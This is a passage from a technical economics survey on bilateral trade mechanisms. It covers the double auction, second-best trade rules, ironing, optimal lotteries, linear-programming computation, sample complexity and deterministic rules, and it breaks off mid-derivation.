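Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed the double auction, whose simplest version sets the price midway between the seller's ask and the buyer's offer. Nobody reports a value in this game, and there is no designer to compute α. With uniform priors, one equilibrium has

ask = 2s/3 + 1/4,

offer = 2b/3 + 1/12.

To check the buyer's side, suppose the seller follows this strategy. Asks are then uniform between 1/4 and 11/12, with density 3/2. If the buyer raises an offer y by a small amount ε, they win extra sales with probability 3ε/2, each worth b − y to them. They also pay ε/2 more on the sales they would have won anyway, which have probability (3/2)·(y − 1/4). The two effects cancel when b − y = (y − 1/4)/2, that is, when y = 2b/3 + 1/12. The seller's calculation is the mirror image. (A buyer with a value below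 1/4 offers more than the item is worth to them under this formula, but no seller asks so little, so the offer is harmless.)

The offer is at least as high as the ask exactly when b exceeds s by at least 1/4, and their midpoint is (s + b + 1/2)/3. The game therefore produces the same sales at the same prices as the second-best mechanism, although both traders shade their bids. By the revelation principle, no voluntary and unsubsidised bargaining procedure has an equilibrium with larger expected gains from trade.

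Williams extended this result to objectives that favour one trader. Loertscher and Marx report that, when the priors are uniform, the game can be made optimal for any weights on the two traders' payoffs by choosing how to divide the difference between offer and ask. If only the seller's payoff counts, the price equals the ask, so the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of (1 + s)/2. The gains are then 1/8, the same as under the best fixed price.

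### Why the match is special

For other priors, the buyer's calculation above has the same form, but the density of asks now depends on the seller's prior and on how steeply the ask rises with s. Take a smooth equilibrium of the midpoint game and a pair whose offer just meets the ask. The buyer's condition and the seller's are

b − offer = ½·(slope of the ask at s)·F_S(s)/f_S(s),

ask − s = ½·(slope of the offer at b)·(1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b).

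Since offer and ask coincide for this pair, adding the two conditions gives

b − s = ½·(slope of the ask)·F_S(s)/f_S(s) + ½·(slope of the offer)·(1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b).

Under the second-best rule, the boundary between trade and no trade is b − s = α·R(s,b), with the constant α in place of both halved slopes. With uniform priors both slopes are 2/3 everywhere, and half of that is 1/3, the second-best α for those priors. With most other priors the slopes vary from type to type. Each trader chooses a bid to maximise their own profit, which gives neither trader a reason to bid so that both slopes equal a common constant.

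Uniform priors are not quite the only exception. Suppose high-value sellers and low-value buyers are more common, with F_S(s) = s² and F_B(b) = 1 − (1 − b)². An ask of 4s/5 + 1/6 and an offer of 4b/5 + 1/30 then form an equilibrium. The pair trades if b − s is at least 1/6, which is again the second-best rule, here with α = 2/5, and achieves about 80 percent of the first-best gains from trade. The example works because both rent terms, s/2 and (1 − b)/2, are still linear.

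Equilibria of the sealed-bid k-double auction rarely match the best mechanism. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, prove that the auction has many equilibria for a class of priors, but that for generic priors (all but exceptional ones) these equilibria achieve less than the best mechanism. Crawford therefore calls the match in the uniform case a coincidence. Gresik (1996), in *Incentive-efficient equilibria of two-party sealed-bid bargaining games*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a strictly increasing equilibrium to meet the weaker standard that no feasible mechanism would benefit some types of trader without harming others.

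### Many equilibria, and how people play

*Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (Leininger, Linhart and Radner, 1989) describes two families of equilibria for uniform priors, one with smooth strategies and one with step-function strategies. The equilibria range from the second best to no gains from trade.

An equilibrium with a single step can lose almost all the gains from trade. For any price p between 0 and 1, suppose the seller asks p if the item is worth less than p to them and 1 otherwise, while the buyer offers p if it is worth more than p to them and 0 otherwise. Neither can do better against the other's strategy, so this is an equilibrium, and it has the same outcome as a fixed price of p. The gains are p·(1 − p)/2, which peak at 1/8 when p = 1/2 and vanish as p approaches 0 or 1.

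Leininger, Linhart and Radner find a similar range for independent priors that are not uniform, and consider their results discouraging for practical use of the game. They add that the game might still be practical if bargainers used only linear strategies. The eight experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* offer some evidence that bargainers behave this way. Subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade, and their behaviour was qualitatively consistent with the linear equilibrium.

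Crawford examines traders who do not play an equilibrium. In the level-k model, a level-1 trader assumes that the other is equally likely to name any price between 0 and 1, and a level-2 trader assumes that the other is at level 1. With uniform priors, two level-1 traders bid so aggressively that they trade only if the gap is at least 1/2, as under the profit-maximising broker, and their expected gains are 1/12. Two level-2 traders each overestimate how aggressive the other will be and make concessions to compensate. They trade whenever the gap is at least 1/6, and their expected gains are 0.154, or 93 percent of the first best. This exceeds the second best of 0.141, which is an upper limit only for traders whose beliefs about each other are correct.

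## Why the best mechanism usually has no formula

With uniform priors, the second-best rule is to trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Blumrosen and Dobzinski complain that there is no such formula for other priors, and that it is also hard to compute how much the mechanism achieves. Their complaint covers several unrelated difficulties. One rules out a formula but leaves the numbers easy to find, while others change the form of the best rule.

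### An equation with a logarithm in it

Keep the seller's value uniform between 0 and 1, but make high buyer values more common, with F_B(b) = b². The buyer's density is then 2b and their rent term is (1 − b²)/(2b). Both priors are regular, so by Theorem 2 the best rule is x^α for some α. A pair trades when

(1 + α)·s < b − α·(1 − b²)/(2b),

which is the same as

b − s > (α/(2(1 + α)))·(b + 1/b).

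The required gap now depends on the buyer's value b, so the boundary between trade and no trade is a curve. The gap shrinks as b rises, because fewer buyers with higher values could imitate this one.

To find α, the designer has to balance the budget. A buyer with value b trades with every seller whose value is below

c(b) = ((2 + α)·b − α/b)/(2(1 + α)),

provided that this is positive, which requires b to exceed √(α/(2 + α)). The buyer's virtual value is (3b − 1/b)/2 and the seller's is 2s, so the budget surplus is

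Λ = ∫ ((3b − 1/b)/2·c(b) − c(b)²)·2b db, for b from √(α/(2 + α)) to 1.

Multiplying this out leaves a term in 1/b, and the integral of 1/b is a logarithm. The result is

Λ = (α·ln(1 + 2/α) − 2(1 − α)/(2 + α)) / (4(1 + α)²).

At α = 0 this equals −1/4, the subsidy that efficient trade would need. The budget balances when

α·ln(1 + 2/α) = 2(1 − α)/(2 + α).

Because α appears both inside and outside the logarithm, we cannot solve for it using ordinary functions. Numerically, α is about 0.299 and λ is about 0.43. The required gap is then 0.115·(b + 1/b), which falls from 0.36 for the lowest-value buyer who ever trades to 0.23 for a buyer with value 1. The expected gains are 0.2175, or 87 percent of the first best. The best fixed price, about 0.55, achieves 80 percent.

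Blumrosen and Dobzinski are right that the formula is missing in this case, but this does little practical harm. The only missing number is α, which is easy to compute, and the rest of the mechanism follows from it. For regular priors the surplus rises with α, so a designer who rounds α up never runs a deficit. Rounding 0.299 to 0.3 loses less than 0.1% of the gains from trade.

### When virtual values fall

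Theorem 2 guarantees a suitable α only if both priors are regular. Suppose instead that the buyer's value is $40 with probability 0.5, $50 with probability 0.1 and $100 with probability 0.4, and the seller's is uniform between $0 and $100. When the buyer has finitely many possible values, the rent that a sale adds is the gap to the next higher value, times the probability of a higher value, divided by the probability of the buyer's own value. A sale to a $50 buyer therefore adds $50·0.4/0.1 = $200 of rent, because it gives the much more common $100 buyers a reason to claim $50. A sale to a $40 buyer adds only $10·0.5/0.5 = $10, and a sale to a $100 buyer adds nothing.

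With weight α on the rents, the three buyers count for

40 − 10α, 50 − 200α and 100.

Once α exceeds 1/19 (about 0.053), the $50 buyer counts for less than the $40 buyer. If the designer uses these numbers anyway and picks the α that balances the budget formula, about 0.134, the $40 buyer trades with sellers up to $34, but the $50 buyer only with sellers up to $20. No payments can make a $50 buyer report honestly under this rule, because x_B has to rise with b.

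The remedy is ironing, which treats the two types alike and counts each at their average. *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions* (Bulow and Roberts, 1989) illustrates this by plotting the buyer's prior as a demand curve, with price on one axis and the probability q that the buyer's value is at least that price on the other. Price times q is the expected revenue from posting that price. The slope of this revenue with respect to q is the marginal revenue, which equals the buyer's virtual value. If the prior is regular, the revenue curve always bends downwards. In the example, posting $100, $50 or $40 gives an expected revenue of $40, $25 or $40 respectively, so the revenue curve has a dent at $50.

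With weight α on the rents, the relevant curve is a mixture of two:

(1 − α)·(total value of the top q buyers) + α·(revenue from selling to them).

The mixed curve's slope is b − α·(1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b), the buyer's side of the rule x^α. Ironing replaces every dent in the curve with a straight segment, which gives the upper edge of the curve's convex hull. All buyers under the same segment get its slope as their ironed value, so they trade equally often. For sellers, the designer starts with the lowest values and takes the lower edge of the hull.

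The bridges give the right answer because x_B is not allowed to decrease. For any rule that meets this condition, replacing the original slopes with the slopes of the hull can only raise the Lagrangian, and it leaves the Lagrangian unchanged if the rule treats everyone under each bridge alike. So if a rule of this second kind is best for the ironed values, it is also best for the original ones. Liu and colleagues prove this for the seller's side with any finite priors.

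### The pooled types depend on the multiplier

The total-value curve never has a dent, because each additional buyer adds less value than the one before. The revenue curve can have dents, and its weight in the mixture is α, so raising α widens existing dents and can create new ones. In the example, the mixed curve has heights of 40, 45 − 20α and 65 − 25α at q = 0.4, 0.5 and 1. The middle point falls below the line joining the other two exactly when α exceeds 1/19.

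The designer cannot tell which types to pool without knowing α, and α depends on which types are pooled. Pooling the $40 and $50 buyers at α = 0.134 leaves an expected deficit of $1.90, because the $50 buyer now trades more often and adds a lot of rent. So α has to go up. The pooled pair counts for (125/3)·(1 − α) dollars on average, and the budget equation becomes

25α² − 146α + 25 = 0,

whose relevant solution is about 0.177. Since this is above 1/19, pooling was indeed right. The equation happens to be quadratic, but a designer had to guess the pooled types before writing it down and check the guess afterwards.

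If the seller's value is instead uniform between $0 and $50 and nothing else changes, the budget is easier to balance and α drops to 0.028. This is below 1/19, so the same $40 and $50 buyers should not be pooled.

| | Seller uniform on $0–$100 | Seller uniform on $0–$50 |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.177 | 0.028 |
| $40 buyer trades with sellers up to | $29.16 | $38.63 |
| $50 buyer trades with sellers up to | $29.16 | $43.14 |
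| $100 buyer trades with sellers up to | $84.99 | $50 (all) |
| Expected gains | $24.29 | $40.44 |
| Share of first best | 96.2% | 99.9% |

The second column also shows that regularity is sufficient for Theorem 2's rule but not necessary. The buyer's ordinary virtual values are $30, −$150 and $100, which is far from regular, but x^α works without ironing because α is so small. Which buyers to pool therefore depends on more than the buyer's prior.

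Ironing the ordinary virtual values once, as a profit-maximising broker would, and then averaging them with the true values gives a different result from averaging first and then ironing. With the first seller, ironing first separates the $40 and $50 buyers again, so the gains are only $24.08 even after the designer rebalances the budget.

Liu and colleagues avoid the circularity by fixing the multiplier before they iron. For each multiplier, they then construct a different regular seller prior whose virtual values equal the ironed ones. This is enough for their purpose because their bound has to hold for every multiplier. A designer who wants the best mechanism for a particular pair of priors still has to find the one multiplier that balances the budget.

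### When the best rule tosses a coin

In the example with three buyer values, the seller's value can fall anywhere in an interval, so the surplus changes smoothly with α. If both traders have only a few possible values, the surplus can jump from negative to positive without passing through zero. No rule x^α then balances the budget exactly, and the designer has to let trade happen with a probability between 0 and 1 for some pairs of values.

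Manea and Maskin's *Withholding and Damage in Bayesian Trade Mechanisms* gives an example with one such pair. The item is worth either s₁ or $3 to the seller and either $1 or $4 to the buyer, where s₁ is a known amount between $0 and $1. All four combinations are equally likely. A sale is worthwhile unless the item is worth $3 to the seller and $1 to the buyer.

The optimal probabilities follow from the same accounting as in Myerson's four-case sale:

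- A sale between s₁ and $4 produces a gain of 4 − s₁ and adds no rent, so it contributes 4 − s₁ to the budget.
- A sale between $3 and $4 produces a gain of 1. It adds a rent of 3 − s₁, because a seller with value s₁ could claim $3. It therefore drains 2 − s₁.
- A sale between s₁ and $1 produces a gain of 1 − s₁ and adds a rent of 3, because a $4 buyer could claim $1. It drains 2 + s₁.

Together the two draining sales need 4, and the budget has only 4 − s₁. The designer should therefore fund the sale with the larger gain per dollar first. This is the one between $3 and $4, which has both a larger gain and a smaller drain. Once it goes ahead for certain, exactly 2 remains in the budget, so the pair (s₁, $1) can trade with probability

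2/(2 + s₁).

At s₁ = $0.50 this probability is 4/5. The expected gains are (0.8·0.5 + 3.5 + 1)/4 = $1.225, or 98 percent of the first best of $1.25. Without a lottery, the designer must allow or forbid each kind of sale. Allowing all three worthwhile sales is infeasible, so the best option is to forbid the sale between the $0.50 seller and the $1 buyer. This reduces the gains to $1.125, or 90 percent of the first best. A fixed price of $3 achieves the same gains. Forbidding the sale between the $3 seller and the $4 buyer instead yields only $1.

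The lottery makes it possible to set prices that keep both traders honest. Suppose a $0.50 seller and a $1 buyer trade at $1, and a $3 seller and a $4 buyer trade at $3, so that the $1 buyer and the $3 seller make no profit. Let p be the price when a $0.50 seller meets a $4 buyer. If all worthwhile sales go ahead, the $4 buyer is honest only if p is at most $2, and the $0.50 seller only if p is at least $2.50, so no price works. If the mediator blocks one in five of the sales between a $0.50 seller and a $1 buyer, the $4 buyer gains less by claiming to be a $1 buyer and is honest at any p up to $2.60. An honest $0.50 seller also loses some sales and now needs p to be at least $2.60. The only price that works is therefore $2.60.

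The budget equation, not the Lagrangian, determines the probability of 4/5. At the multiplier for this example (λ = 1/5, α = 1/6), the gain from the pair ($0.50, $1) exactly equals its weighted rent, so any probability of trade gives the same Lagrangian. On average, the mechanism loses 12.5 cents if α is slightly smaller, because the pair always trades, and has a surplus of 50 cents if α is slightly larger, because the pair never trades. Manea and Maskin's formula gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for every s₁ between 0 and 1, so the lottery does not depend on the particular numbers in this example.

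At s₁ = 0 the probability reaches 1 and the mechanism is fully efficient. Lowering s₁ can therefore raise total welfare, even though it makes the item less valuable to the low-value seller. Manea and Maskin calculate that damaging an item worth $0.40 to the low-value seller until it is worthless to them would raise welfare from $2.975 to $3. The low-value seller would consent to the damage, because they expect at least $1.50 from the mechanism. The effect reverses once s₁ exceeds √6 − 2, or about $0.45. When both traders have finitely many possible values, neither burning money nor withholding the item from both traders can improve on the best mechanism.

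### Monotone on average or for every pair

Incentive compatibility restricts only the averages x_S and x_B. A seller with a higher value cannot sell more often on average, but can sell more often to a buyer with some particular value. This seems to leave the designer with many more rules to search than the pointwise monotone ones, in which x(s,b) never rises with s for fixed b and never falls with b for fixed s.

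Suppose each trader has a low or a high value with equal probability. Under one rule, the low seller always sells to the high buyer and never to the low buyer, while the high seller sells to the low buyer half the time and never to the high buyer. This rule is not pointwise monotone, because the low buyer trades more often with the high seller than with the low seller. But the seller's average probability of trade falls from 1/2 to 1/4 as the seller's value goes from low to high, and the buyer's rises from 1/4 to 1/2 as the buyer's value does, so both averages move in the right direction.

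Another rule has the same averages. Every pair trades with probability 1/2, except that the high seller never sells to the low buyer. This one is pointwise monotone. It also produces the same gains from trade, because

E[(b − s)·x(s,b)] = E[b·x_B(b)] − E[s·x_S(s)],

and the right-hand side contains only averages. The same is true of the rents and hence of Λ.

Such a replacement always exists when the values are independent. Yang and Yang (2025), in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications*, take this result from Gutmann and colleagues, who proved in 1991 that if any rule generates a pair of monotone averages, some pointwise monotone rule generates them too. The designer therefore loses nothing by considering only pointwise monotone rules. If a broker needs to break even only in expectation, such a rule can also make honesty a dominant strategy. If the budget must instead balance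 in every sale, the replacement does not generally make honesty dominant, because the strict requirements together leave little beyond fixed prices.

### One lottery is enough

When both priors have densities but neither is regular, ironing can pool an interval of sellers and an interval of buyers at the same ironed value. The pairs of these sellers and buyers form a rectangle in the (s, b) plane, and the Lagrangian does not determine whether they trade. Yang and Yang point out that ironing alone allows countably many such rectangles, each with its own probability of trade. They prove that one rectangle with one probability is always enough, for any independent continuous priors and any weights on the payoffs of the different types. Equal weights correspond to maximising the gains from trade.

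Their argument uses extreme points, which are the members of a convex set that are not averages of two other members. The pairs of averages (x_S, x_B) that the designer can choose from form a convex set, and the gains are linear in these averages, so some extreme point is optimal. Without the budget constraint, every extreme point comes from a rule with no lottery, under which the buyer and seller trade only when their pair of values lies on one side of a monotone boundary. The budget adds a single linear constraint, and every extreme point then comes from either one such rule or a mixture of two. In a mixture, one rule allows all the trades of the other plus some additional ones, which Yang and Yang show always form a rectangle.

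Myerson's sale helps show why other shapes can be ruled out. In his plan, each kind of sale with one reluctant trader goes ahead with probability 5/6. The designer could raise one probability and lower the other by the same amount, without changing the budget or the gains, until one sale is certain and the other has probability 2/3. Myerson's plan is the average of this new plan and its mirror image, so it is not an extreme point, and a plan with one lottery achieves the same gains as his plan with two. For lottery regions with more complicated shapes, Yang and Yang construct similar shifts that keep both averages monotone.

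Yang and Yang call the resulting mechanisms markup-pooling mechanisms. The designer sets a markup function φ that never decreases and lets a pair trade when the buyer's value b is at least φ(s), where s is the seller's report. If the report lies in one particular interval, the designer first replaces it with the lower end of the interval with some probability k, and with the upper end otherwise, then applies the same test. A buyer whose value lies between the two resulting thresholds therefore trades with these sellers with probability k. In a numerical example with randomly drawn priors and welfare weights on a 50-by-50 grid, the best rule they compute has exactly this form.

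This result describes the shape of the best rule for priors that Theorem 2 does not cover, but it gives no formula for φ, the interval or k, all of which depend on the priors and must together balance the budget.

With continuous values, the designer can avoid even this one lottery by giving up pointwise monotonicity. Let u be the seller's rank among the pooled sellers and v the buyer's rank among the pooled buyers, both running from 0 to 1. If a pair trades whenever the fractional part of u + v is below k, each pooled seller trades with a share k of the pooled buyers, and vice versa. Each trader's average chance of trading is the same as with the lottery, and so are the gains and the budget. However, a seller may now win a sale to a particular buyer by claiming a higher value, so honesty is optimal only for traders who do not know the other's value.

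Yang and Yang prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If a mechanism has no lotteries and makes honesty a dominant strategy, any other mechanism that gives every type the same expected payoff as it does must have the same pairs trading. A designer whose best rule contains a lottery can therefore remove either the lottery or the reliance on traders' beliefs, but not both. In Manea and Maskin's example, the designer cannot even remove the lottery, because it applies to a single seller value and a single buyer value, and a single value has no ranks within it that could replace the lottery.

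## Computing the best mechanism numerically

If each trader has finitely many possible values, a designer can compute the second best by solving a linear program, without a formula for φ, the pooled interval or k. The program is linear because the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. For independent values, the unknowns are the trade probabilities, one for each pair of buyer and seller values.

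### The linear program for independent values

Put both traders' possible values on a grid t_0, t_1, ..., t_N with a constant step δ. Let f_S(i) be the probability that the seller's value is t_i and F_S(i) the probability that it is at most t_i, with f_B(j) and F_B(j) defined in the same way for the buyer. Liu and colleagues prove that the second best is the largest value of

Σ (t_j − t_i)·f_S(i)·f_B(j)·x(i,j), summed over all i and j,

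when every x(i,j) lies between 0 and 1 and

x_S(i) ≥ x_S(i+1), x_B(j) ≤ x_B(j+1), Λ(x) ≥ 0.

Here x_S(i) and x_B(j) are the usual averages over the other trader's values, and

Λ(x) = Σ (t_j·f_B(j) − δ·(1 − F_B(j)))·x_B(j) − Σ (t_i·f_S(i) + δ·F_S(i−1))·x_S(i),

where the first sum runs over buyer values and the second over seller values. The terms with δ are the rents.

With n grid points, the program has n² unknowns, 2(n − 1) monotonicity constraints and one budget constraint. It doesn't include payments, because suitable ones can be calculated from the trade probabilities. Standard algorithms solve any linear program in time that grows at most polynomially with its size, so finding the best mechanism is computationally tractable. Dobzinski and Shaulker's complaint that the 1983 characterisation is hard to compute for independent values is therefore true only in the sense that the answer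 is hard to write down or analyse by hand.

The program also avoids the circular search for the multiplier and the pooled types, since a solver finds both at once. For each λ ≥ 0, gains plus λ·Λ(x) has a maximum over the monotone rules x. Liu and colleagues use linear programming duality to show that the second best equals the smallest of these maxima, so the maximum for any λ is an upper limit on the second best.

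### From continuous priors to a grid

Suppose the values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues use a grid with step 2^(−M), rounding the seller's value up to the next grid point and the buyer's value down. The designer solves the linear program for the rounded priors, then applies the solution to real traders by rounding their reports the same way.

The resulting mechanism is feasible for the original priors. Traders whose values round to the same grid point trade equally often, so both averages remain monotone, and Λ is the same as on the grid. The gains are at least as large as the program's figure, because rounding understates the gap between the two values.

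Rounding changes each value by at most 2^(−M), so it shrinks the gap between the buyer's and seller's values by at most 2^(1−M). The first best of the rounded priors is therefore below the true first best by at most the same amount, which is less than 0.002 for M = 10.

For the second best, Liu and colleagues show only that the grid's value never exceeds the true one, which is enough for their purpose. The grid's value also converges to the true one whenever the first best is positive. If the designer averages the true optimum over each cell of the grid, its gains and its budget change by at most a few grid steps. The designer can cover any resulting deficit by running, with a small probability, a different mechanism that charges the buyer more than it pays the seller. The resulting loss in gains from trade vanishes as the grid becomes finer.

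With uniform priors, the exact second best is 9/64, or 0.140625, so it is possible to check how well the grid does:

| Grid step | Unknowns | Gains according to the program | Gains with the original priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 289 | 0.1222 | 0.13965 |
| 1/64 | 4,225 | 0.1362 | 0.14056 |
| 1/256 | 66,049 | 0.1395 | 0.14062 |

In the solution with a step of 1/64, a pair trades for certain if their rounded values are at least 16 steps apart and with probability 0.49 if they are 15 steps apart. This is very close to the exact rule, which requires a gap of 1/4.

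### A joint distribution: payments become unknowns

If the values are correlated, let f(i,j) be the probability that the seller's value is t_i and the buyer's is t_j. The designer now needs a second unknown for each pair, the expected payment p(i,j) from buyer to seller. (The price of a sale would not do as the unknown, because multiplying it by the probability of trade gives a product of two unknowns.) A seller with value t_i is honest if, for every false report t_k,

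Σ f(i,j)·(p(i,j) − t_i·x(i,j)) ≥ Σ f(i,j)·(p(k,j) − t_i·x(k,j)),

with both sums over j. The beliefs f(i,j) belong to the seller's true type, so they are the same on both sides, and they are known numbers. The constraint is therefore linear in x and p. So are the buyer's honesty constraints, and so is interim individual rationality, which requires the left-hand side to be at least zero. To require individual rationality ex post and rule out side payments, the designer adds

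t_i·x(i,j) ≤ p(i,j) ≤ t_j·x(i,j)

for every pair. A program with 2n² unknowns and a number of constraints proportional to n² thus finds the best mechanism for any finite joint distribution. What correlation destroys is the reduction to the allocation rule alone.

Myerson's four-case sale is small enough to show the difference. Keep each trader's two values equally likely, but let the two eager types ($0 and $100) meet with probability a and each of the two cases with one reluctant trader occur with probability c, so that a + c = 1/2. Suppose that no money moves without a sale. If both kinds of reluctant sale go ahead with probability x, the honesty constraints of the two eager types add up to

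100a + 40c·x ≥ 160a·x.

With a = c = 1/4 this gives Myerson's 5/6. With a = 0.3 and c = 0.2, x can be at most 3/4, and the mechanism achieves 95 percent of the first best. With a = 0.2 and c = 0.3, x can be 1, so every worthwhile sale goes ahead. A designer who applied the 1983 formula to the two separate priors would choose 5/6 in all three cases. In the second case, no prices would keep both eager traders honest, and in the third, the mediator would block worthwhile sales unnecessarily.

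Payments can also be eliminated from the linear program if honesty has to be a dominant strategy, because a bidder's beliefs about the others' reports then do not matter. *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy* (2010) gives a linear program for an auctioneer's revenue with correlated values in which the allocation probabilities are the only unknowns. The payments have to stay in the program only when values are correlated and honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium rather than a dominant strategy.

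A linear program with payments is also useful where nobody has a good description of the best mechanism. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (Bergemann, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses one for markets with many buyers, sellers and possible trades. Types are independent across traders, but each trader can have several values, which may be correlated with each other in any way. The results come from the program's dual and don't require a description of the best mechanism.

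### Learning the priors from samples

Both programs take the distributions as given. *Sample Complexity of the Second-Best Bilateral Trade* (Shi, Liu and Wan, 2026) considers a designer who has only m past values from each side of the market, drawn from independent priors. The designer must use these values to produce a mechanism that is honest, voluntary and free of subsidy under the *true* priors, with gains close to the second best.

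The mechanisms in the paper use threshold payments, which make honesty a dominant strategy and ensure that nobody loses by taking part, whatever the priors. Whether the budget balances, however, depends on the priors. Suppose a designer believes that both values are uniform between $0 and $100 and allows trade only when the buyer's value b exceeds the seller's value s by at least $25, with the buyer paying s + 25 and the seller receiving b − 25. If high buyer values are in fact more common, with F_B(b) = (b/100)², traders still report honestly, but the designer loses an average of 88 cents per pair of traders.

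Shi and colleagues therefore solve the linear program on a grid made of the sampled values and require a surplus large enough to absorb the sampling error, rather than just no deficit. The program has on the order of m² unknowns and constraints, so it also takes only polynomial time. To show that the surplus requirement lowers the optimal value only slightly, they mix the true optimal mechanism with one that posts a higher price to the buyer than to the seller and keeps the difference. Some two-price mechanism of this kind always earns a surplus of at least a constant fraction of the first best, up to a logarithmic factor.

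For regular priors on values between 0 and H, the designer needs about H²/ε² samples from each side to come within ε of the second best, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Coming within 1 percent of H thus takes on the order of 10,000 samples from each side. No method can do substantially better. The proof compares two markets with uniform sellers and almost uniform buyers. In the first market, buyers with values between H/2 and 2H/3 are slightly more common, by a proportion of order η, and buyers with values below H/8 are slightly rarer. The second market reverses these differences. Any mechanism that needs no subsidy in the second market loses gains from trade of order ηH in the first, so the designer has to tell the two markets apart, which takes about 1/η² samples.

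If the second best itself is small, an error of ε may be most of it. Shi and colleagues therefore also ask for a guarantee in relative terms. To lose at most a fraction r of the second best, the designer needs about

(H/SB)·(1/r²)

samples from each side, where SB is the second best. Setting ε = r·SB in the earlier bound would give the square of H/SB. Shi and colleagues avoid the square by first estimating the scale of the gains from a separate batch of samples and then searching only among mechanisms of that scale.

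The remaining factor H/SB is unavoidable, because almost all the gains may come from rare buyers with high values. Suppose only one buyer in 1,000 has a value high enough for a worthwhile trade, and within this group the two possible markets differ as before. The second best and the loss from choosing the wrong mechanism both become about 1,000 times smaller, so the relative loss is unchanged. But only one sample in 1,000 now helps the designer tell the two markets apart. The designer therefore needs on the order of 100,000 samples to come within 10 percent of the second best, compared with about 100 if such buyers were common.

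When a seller learns to auction an item for maximum revenue, relative guarantees like this one do not depend on the size of that maximum. The two problems differ probably because an auctioneer with slightly wrong priors earns a little less but breaks no constraint, whereas a mediator with slightly wrong priors may run a deficit. If values are unbounded but not heavy-tailed, the factor H/SB becomes (E[b] + E[s])/SB, again up to logarithmic factors.

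Very few samples are enough for a much weaker guarantee. *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade with Samples* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studies a mechanism in which one trader sets a take-it-or-leave-it price that would have maximised their profit on a sample of the other's values. If the right trader sets the price, and the sample contains at least one value at which that trader could trade profitably, the expected gains from trade are at least 1/25.2 of the first best. The buyer pays the seller directly, so the budget always balances.

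### Rules without lotteries

If a designer wants a rule under which each pair either trades or does not, each x(i,j) must be 0 or 1, and the linear program becomes an integer program, for which no generally fast method is known. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, prove that without side payments, designing the best deterministic mechanism is NP-complete, while the version with lotteries is tractable. Their result covers a broad class of problems, so it leaves open whether the case of one buyer and one seller is hard.

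With continuous, regular priors, the difficulty does not arise, because the rule in Theorem 2 of Myerson and Satterthwaite has no lotteries. Similarly, *Deterministic implementation in single-item auctions* (2025) proves that, with such priors, deterministic dominant-strategy auctions can reach every efficient combination of revenue and welfare that randomised Bayesian auctions can.

The problem can be harder when there are finitely many possible values. The closest analogue is an auctioneer who maximises welfare while keeping revenue above some floor, just as the mediator in bilateral trade maximises gains while keeping the budget surplus at or above zero. Diakonikolas, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2012), in *Efficiency-Revenue Trade-offs in Auctions*, prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a deterministic auction can meet given targets for both welfare and revenue, even with two bidders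 whose values are independent and regular. They construct many near-ties between the bidders. The auctioneer can award the item to either bidder in each near-tie, and each choice changes welfare by a small amount. Hitting a target exactly then requires finding a subset of given numbers with a given sum, which is a classic hard problem.

This hardness is weak, meaning that it depends on numbers with many digits. For two bidders, Diakonikolas and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that comes as close as desired to any achievable combination, even if the values are correlated.

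Their theorem does not automatically carry over to bilateral trade, but when the values are independent, finding the best deterministic rule with dominant strategies is at most hard in this weak sense. For each buyer value, such a rule sets the highest seller value at which trade occurs, and this threshold never falls as the buyer's value rises. Both the gains and Λ are sums over the pairs of values that trade. A designer can therefore go through the buyer values in increasing order and record the largest gains so far for each combination of threshold and running budget total. If the probabilities and values are fractions with a modest common denominator, there are few possible totals and the method is fast.

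Maximising a broker's profit is easier, because there is no separate budget target to track. Gerstgrasser, Goldberg and Koutsoupias, in *Revenue Maximization for Market Intermediation with Correlated Priors*, allow any joint distribution on n values per trader and require honesty to be a dominant strategy. For one seller and one buyer, they find the best deterministic mechanism in time proportional to n³, or n⁴ if the broker may buy the item without reselling it. Their algorithm goes through the seller's values one at a time, and the profit each choice adds depends on the other choices only through a single threshold. With two buyers and one seller, the version in which the broker may keep the item is NP-hard.

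Maximising profit is different from maximising gains, as the broker's rule for uniform priors illustrates. But the algorithm could also maximise the gains plus λ times the profit for any fixed λ, because the gains, like the profit, are a sum over pairs. The right λ leads to the second best if lotteries are allowed, but may not if they aren't. Diakonikolas and colleagues show for auctions that the frontier between welfare and revenue can bend inwards without lotteries, and that a search over λ then misses entire sections of the frontier.

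## How much the best mechanism secures when it cannot be written down

A linear program finds the second best for one pair of priors at a time, so it does not show how low the second best can fall across all pairs. In the examples so far, the second best was never much below 80 percent of the first best. A single pair of priors with a poor second best sets an upper limit on the share of the first best that can be guaranteed. A lower limit is harder to prove because it must hold for every pair, including the many whose best mechanism has no formula.

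### Bounds before 2026

Blumrosen and Mizrahi obtained their upper limit by solving the 1983 characterisation for one family of priors, for which the second best can be as low as 2/e of the first best, about 73.6 percent.

Exponential priors lead to the same number. Suppose the buyer's value is exponentially distributed with mean $1, and the seller's value falls short of some large amount H by an exponentially distributed amount, also with mean $1. Both rent terms are then $1 for nearly every type, so each sale adds $2 of rent, and the best rule is to trade whenever the gap b − s is at least some k. Among pairs with b > s, the gap is almost exactly exponential with mean $1. Because an exponential distribution is memoryless, pairs with a gap of at least k have an average gap of k + 1. The budget balances when this average equals the $2 of rents, so k = 1. A share 1/e of the worthwhile pairs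 then trade, with an average gain of $2, while the average over all worthwhile pairs is $1, so the mechanism secures 2/e, or about 74%, of the possible gains.

Lower limits came from mechanisms simple enough to analyse. In the random-offer mechanism, a coin toss decides which trader makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Brustle and colleagues showed that the better of the two offers secures at least half of the second best. Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, give a short reason that also covers the coin toss. At λ = 1, the Lagrangian splits into two parts:

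E[(b − s)·x] + Λ(x) = E[(b − (1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b) − s)·x] + E[(b − s − F_S(s)/f_S(s))·x].

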